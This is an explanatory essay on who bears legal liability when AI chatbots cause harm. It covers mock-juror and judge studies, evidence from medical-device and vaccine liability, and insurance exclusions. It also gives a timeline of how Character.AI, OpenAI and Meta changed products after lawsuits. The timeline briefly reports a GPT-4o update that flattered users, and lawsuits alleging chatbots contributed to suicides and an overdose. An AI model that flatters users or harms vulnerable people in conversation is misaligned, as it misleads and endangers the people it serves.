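Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, some of whom judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, half did. When the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters did, although the radiologist had made the same mistake in every version. Participants became more lenient after learning how often the AI was wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed,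 support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew how often scans that the AI had cleared were abnormal.

How the radiologist used the AI also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by members of the same team, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who disagreed with an AI's correct warning. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The researchers worry that fear of such verdicts will push doctors to agree with the AI and order unnecessary tests.

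These experiments tested only the doctor's liability. Participants could not assign any liability to the company that made the AI, so the results can't show whether they would have blamed it.

### How far mock jurors resemble real ones

Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey gave up, perhaps many of them at the screening questions on arithmetic and legal concepts. Those who finished were probably better than an ordinary jury at handling percentages. Each scenario was one paragraph long, and participants had to take its facts as given. Real jurors hear days of testimony, including from rival experts, and much of their work is deciding whom to believe.

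The mock jurors did not deliberate with one another. In deliberation, a juror who wanted to blame the AI might drop the idea after others objected, or might persuade them. One juror's move from 50% to 49% also wouldn't change the verdict unless enough of the others agreed. The calculator was artificial too, since courts don't always tell jurors how their percentages will affect the award.

The experiments are therefore better evidence that a tendency exists than of its size. They suggest that some jurors will blame an AI system and disagree about who should bear its share of the blame, but they do not support predicting that 27% of real verdicts will shift fault to a victim or user. These doubts apply least to the judges' study, because its participants decide real cases, often alone.

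### A proposal for joint liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislatures apply joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an unintended harm. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some environmental harms, such as toxic spills. Colorado's new rule may instead limit each company's liability to its own share.

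Joint liability would protect the author of the leaked novel if the editor had no money. Under the third participant's verdict, the author would then collect $75,000 instead of $30,000. Joint liability would not help where the AI's blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. Of 58 answers that had put no fault on the company, only two changed after participants learned about joint liability. Both raised the company's share to 10%, and in one of them the company could have owed $90,000. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the risk is small, but they did not tell participants whether the user in each case could pay. Jurors would invent fault mainly because the user was too poor to pay, and real jurors can often guess that a voice-cloning fan has less money than an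 AI company.

Joint liability would also magnify any bias against machines. If jurors resemble the judges who put nine extra points of fault on a driverless taxi, they would assign some companies a small share of fault they did not deserve, and those companies would then owe the whole award. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the cost could slow smaller developers. The rule would also cover users, so if the AI company went bankrupt, the restaurant owner could owe the neighbour the company's share of the damages for the deleted records.

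Another approach would stop blame from shifting to victims as well as to users. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two shares. Courts could let jurors give an AI system a share and add it to the company's in the same way. In the case of the novel, the company would bear 55% whichever of the three participants sat on the jury. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the comparison with employees but do not commit to it. However, a company would also have to pay for blame that jurors placed on its AI by mistake, as some participants may have done in the kidnapping case, where the police could not tell whether the scammer had used the AI's recording.

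## What changes after companies are held liable

A company found liable may make its product safer, stop selling it, or pay the damages and change nothing. No American jury appears to have held a developer liable for what its chatbot told someone, so the best statistical evidence about how companies respond comes from medical devices and drugs. State liability laws for those products differ and have sometimes changed abruptly, which allows economists to compare how companies behave under different rules.

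### Lawsuits and new inventions

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, compares large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using what each paid for liability insurance to measure its legal risk. At the average insurance cost, liability raised the share of resources going to research by 15%, but at very high costs it lowered that share. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims over defective designs. However, companies that invent more may also make riskier products and pay more for insurance as a result, which could explain some of the link. An AI developer that spent 15% more on research might also use the money to make its model more capable instead of safer.

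Between 1985 and 2005, many US states capped damages for pain and suffering, which lowered the cost of malpractice claims for doctors. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that patents for medical instruments were about 14% lower under a cap, with most of the drop coming after five years. The drop was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Critics of litigation had expected caps to encourage invention. The study found no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so a general slump in those states is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

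The researchers think doctors buy safer devices partly to avoid lawsuits. In their model, a doctor values a device at b − rH, where b is the patient's benefit, r is the chance of a bad outcome, and H is what the doctor expects such an outcome to cost in claims. Suppose an old device has b = 0.50 and r = 0.40, and a safer new one has b = 0.45 and r = 0.10. If H is 0.5, the old device is worth 0.30 to the doctor and the new one 0.40, so the doctor buys the new one. If a cap on damages cuts H to 0.1, the old device is worth 0.46 and the new one 0.44, so the doctor buys the old one and the inventor of the safer device loses the sale.

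Hospitals and health apps that buy AI models are in the same position as the doctor. Fear of lawsuits could make them pay more for a model that gets doses right, but only if they can identify it. Patents measure invention, so a fall in patents doesn't prove that more patients were harmed.

Lawsuits can also hit a supplier that earns little from the dangerous product. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for implants other than jaw and breast implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, as suppliers withdrew from the market. Foreign implant makers, which had easier access to other suppliers, did better than American ones. The paper estimates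 that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries they might have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo say this could happen again in AI, because small firms may depend on a few large suppliers and go bankrupt before paying a big claim. The developer in Ruth's case might decide that health apps earn too little to justify the lawsuits and refuse to serve them. But a developer can train its model to decline questions about doses, whereas DuPont could do little to stop a badly designed jaw joint from failing. An exemption like the one for polymers would therefore weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm.

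*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), the most direct study of lawsuits against manufacturers, follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. It found that during litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the disputed category. Other companies in the category cut back by about half as much. The defendants did not slow down in their other product lines or patent less, and their applications recovered from around the second year after the litigation ended.

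Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also had fewer reports of death and injury, and these reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. The researchers didn't know how many patients used each device, so lower use could explain some of the improvement. Patents, which they measured separately, also suggested more work on safety.

A developer can change a chatbot in weeks, so a seven-year pause is unlikely. The device study suggests that a drop in new products during litigation can be temporary and can come with safer designs. Nobody can repeat the study for AI yet, because there is no chatbot equivalent of the FDA's records of device problems.

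### Liability alongside a regulator

Congress largely shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits when the compensation fund for vaccine injuries began operating in 1988. In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) found that vaccine prices had risen with the lawsuits and fell after the change, and they found no evidence that vaccines became less safe. Earlier research they cite attributed up to 90% of the price of the whooping cough combination vaccine to liability. They argue that the FDA already required a certain level of safety, so liability mainly acted as a tax that deterred some patients.

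Their reasoning is a poor argument for shielding chatbot makers from liability today. In the same model, removing liability can make people worse off when no agency checks the product before sale, and general chatbots don't need any agency's approval. The reasoning would be more relevant if a regulator tested AI models against a strict standard. Even then, severe vaccine injuries are rare enough that a small loss of safety could go unnoticed.

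Holding a company liable can also make someone else less careful. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, compared states that limit punitive damages against drug makers with states that don't. In the states without limits, prescriptions per visit were 7.4% higher where doctors also faced full liability, but 5.2% lower where the law capped doctors' liability. Patients who sue both often go easy on the doctor in return for testimony against the manufacturer, so the prospect of a large award against the company protects the doctor. The percentages compare raw averages, but the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for other differences.

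More prescriptions do not always mean more harm, but a rule that held only the developer liable for Ruth's overdose could lead the app company to skip its own dose check.

One state's liability law may also have little effect on the design of a product sold nationally. Michigan gave makers of FDA-approved drugs immunity until 13 February 2024, and witnesses told legislators that it had kept residents out of many national cases, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*. The immunity clearly affected who could get compensation, but manufacturers were unlikely to design a more dangerous pill for Michigan alone. An AI developer that sells one model in every state has a similar reason to ignore small differences in state law.

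### What AI companies changed, and when

Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their chatbots since families began suing, but lawsuits were only one of the pressures on them.

| Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI adds a suicide-helpline message and new limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies | It announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
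| April 2025 | Users complain that an update has made GPT-4o flatter them | OpenAI withdraws the update within days |
| August 2025 | Reuters reveals that Meta's internal rules allowed romantic chats with children | Meta says it will train its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers |
| September 2025 | The Raines have just sued, and the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
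| November 2025 | California has signed SB 243, and two senators have proposed banning companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s |
| February 2026 | More than a dozen lawsuits blame GPT-4o, and few people still use it | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

Lawsuits don't seem to be the only reason companies changed their products. OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued, but it had withdrawn the flattering update in April, before anyone had sued over a death linked to GPT-4o. Meta acted about two weeks after a news report. Character.AI announced its ban a year after Garcia's lawsuit and one day after the senators introduced their bill. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop GPT-4o, since it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

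The effect of a lawsuit is hard to estimate because these companies usually made their changes for everyone at about the same time, which leaves no similar group of users without the change for comparison. A lawsuit may also cause a change indirectly, through the news coverage and legislation that follow it. Reporters covered Adam Raine's death because his parents sued, and parents with pending lawsuits then testified to the Senate.

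Sam Nelson's mother told his story to the news site SFGate before she considered suing. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, told the family that the story had not made OpenAI change course but that a lawsuit could, and gave Character.AI's ban as an example, according to *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Jain has been involved in nearly half of the chatbot lawsuits, so she has an interest in that conclusion.

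After the SFGate story but before Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI retired the model he had used, although other families were already suing over it. Besides damages, the parents want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, a service that lets users upload medical records. Such an order would be much easier to attribute to a lawsuit than a voluntary update would be.

### Whether the harmful behaviour declined

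OpenAI published the most direct measurements in October 2025. It said an update to GPT-5 had made replies about suicide and self-harm 65% less likely to fall short of its standards in recent use. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, 91% of the updated model's replies met the standards, up from 77% for the previous version.

OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and published the results while families were suing it. The figures are still useful evidence that its model changed, but they don't show that fewer people hurt themselves. OpenAI also did not say how much of the improvement it would have made without the lawsuits. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate that harmful replies became less likely between 2024 and 2025 isn't an independent check, because it started from OpenAI's data too.

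No published study appears to have followed the teenagers whom Character.AI shut out. Some may have stopped using companion chatbots, while others may have lied about their age or moved to an app with fewer safeguards. The company's records could show a fall in harmful conversations with minors even if the total across all apps stayed the same. Parental controls protect only children whose parents know about the chatbot and link their accounts.

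An outside auditor could get better evidence with a random sample of conversations from before and after each change, rated by people who didn't know which version had produced them. California's new audits may eventually make this possible, though the ratings would not show whether injuries had changed.

### Insurance

Weil hopes that insurers will police AI companies, but many are preparing to exclude AI from their policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Most businesses rely on commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure a customer or passer-by. ISO, an organisation that drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written an exclusion for generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that thousands of these general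 liability policies already include it.

Other insurance policies don't mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the exclusions as well. Suppose a builder uses a chatbot to draft a work plan, a wall falls on a neighbour, and the policy excludes injuries "arising out of" generative AI. The insurer and the builder would disagree about whether the plan or the bricks caused the collapse.

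*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found that no admitted insurance product replaces the lost cover. "Admitted" means that the insurer is licensed in the state, whose guarantee fund usually helps policyholders if the insurer fails. Specialist cover is available from the German insurer Munich Re, which has covered failures of AI systems since 2018, and from Armilla, a Canadian company that began selling cover through the Lloyd's market in London in 2025. Specialist insurers can test a system before they set a price, which is the check Weil wants.

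The effect of an insurance exclusion depends on how much money the company has. A rich company that must pay for its own accidents has more reason to prevent them. If the company can't afford to pay a judgment, the exclusion mainly leaves victims with less money.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must tell buyers about serious risks. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* on 26 October 2026, and about 94 pages of it describe such risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm. Weil gives a similar reason for doubting that ordinary damages can deter the largest risks.

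The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen, since listing a risk also protects a company from shareholders who might later accuse it of hiding that risk. It is better evidence that the company's lawyers don't regard insurance as a solution. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document counts harm to other people only where it might cost Anthropic money. If victims never sue, the filing can leave out their injuries. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would cover harm to workers and the public.

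### Penalties and costs of doing business

A payment deters a company if continuing as before would cost more than changing. The size of the payment matters less than whether it rises with the harm. A fixed payment for past conduct gives a company little financial reason to change if it expects no more lawsuits. Court-enforced rules, such as Meta's time limits for teenagers, can force a change even when the company could easily afford to pay.

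Liability payments can reduce harm even when companies treat them as a cost of doing business. When the tobacco companies settled with the states in 1998, their yearly payments depended partly on how many cigarettes they sold. The largest companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack on the day of the deal, and higher prices lead people to smoke less. Most people use ChatGPT without paying, so OpenAI could not pass on its legal costs in the same way. It would have to limit free use, charge subscribers more or accept lower profits.

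Companies have a harder time treating punitive damages as routine because California doesn't let them insure against such awards. A possible punitive award would worry a small developer more than OpenAI, unless the jury based the amount on the company's wealth, which California allows.

### Confidential settlements

Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia and other families without disclosing the terms. Courts can also keep evidence secret. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest federal proceedings over defective products in the previous 20 years.

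Galasso and Luo's study of medical devices is one of the few to measure how hiding evidence affects lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many problems in summaries that it did not publish. This hidden database received 5.8 million reports. Problems in the public database made lawsuits more likely, but additional problems in the hidden one did not. If the same holds for chatbots, a settlement that keeps test results secret prevents some later lawsuits as well as ending the current one.

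Companies say they would offer less money without confidentiality, some families want privacy, and settling can get a family compensation years sooner. These are good reasons to hide the amount paid or a child's medical history, but they don't justify hiding a test that found a danger to other users. A 1990 Florida law forbids courts from concealing a public hazard and voids agreements that do so. Nobody appears to have tested in court whether a chatbot counts as a public hazard.

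### Research and features that companies avoid

Ramakrishnan warned that liability can give developers a reason not to investigate their own models. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic telling investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". In September 2025, former Meta researchers told senators that the company's lawyers had blocked or altered research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied the allegation.

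A company might also delay a safer design because a jury could see the change as an admission that the old one was defective. Galasso and Luo heard this worry from people in the device industry, and it may explain why new products returned only after the litigation ended. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove a defect, but California's state courts allow it in strict liability cases, and most of the chatbot lawsuits are there. OpenAI introduced its parental controls even though the Raines might use them as evidence of a defect.

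A company that avoids testing still risks liability, because a jury can find it careless for failing to test. Legislators could reduce companies' remaining fear of testing by requiring every developer to run and report certain tests, so that no company would be worse off for having tested. They could also bar plaintiffs from using a quick safety fix as proof of a defect. Plaintiffs would lose some evidence, but they could still use the test results and earlier complaints.

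Liability may also lead companies to remove features that help people. The Raines want ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, which OpenAI argues would violate the First Amendment. A chatbot that ended every such conversation might cut off someone who had told nobody else. Character.AI's ban stopped harmless storytelling along with dangerous attachments. When OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, enough users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Their attachment shows that they valued the model, but plaintiffs are suing over the same kind of attachment.

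Under California's risk-benefit test, a company can defend a risky feature by showing its benefits. The injured person is in court, but the people the feature helped usually aren't. The company can present data on those people if it has collected any.

### Small developers

A lawsuit costs roughly the same to defend whether the company is large or small. If defending Ruth's case through discovery cost $1 million, the app company would spend a quarter of its $4 million in assets before any verdict, while the expense would barely affect a large developer. Startups may therefore settle weak claims or avoid health and mental health products. The implant study suggests that they could also lose their supplier.

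Exempting small companies would leave their victims without a remedy, and a company with few employees can reach many people. Character Technologies had fewer than 200 employees when Sewell Setzer died, and its app had millions of users. A threshold based on the number of users would reflect the danger better than one based on staff or revenue. Legislators could also lower the cost of proof by letting a small company show that it had used a tested model and followed the developer's safety instructions. The developer would then be liable for the model and would have a reason to fix the dose problem for every app that uses it.
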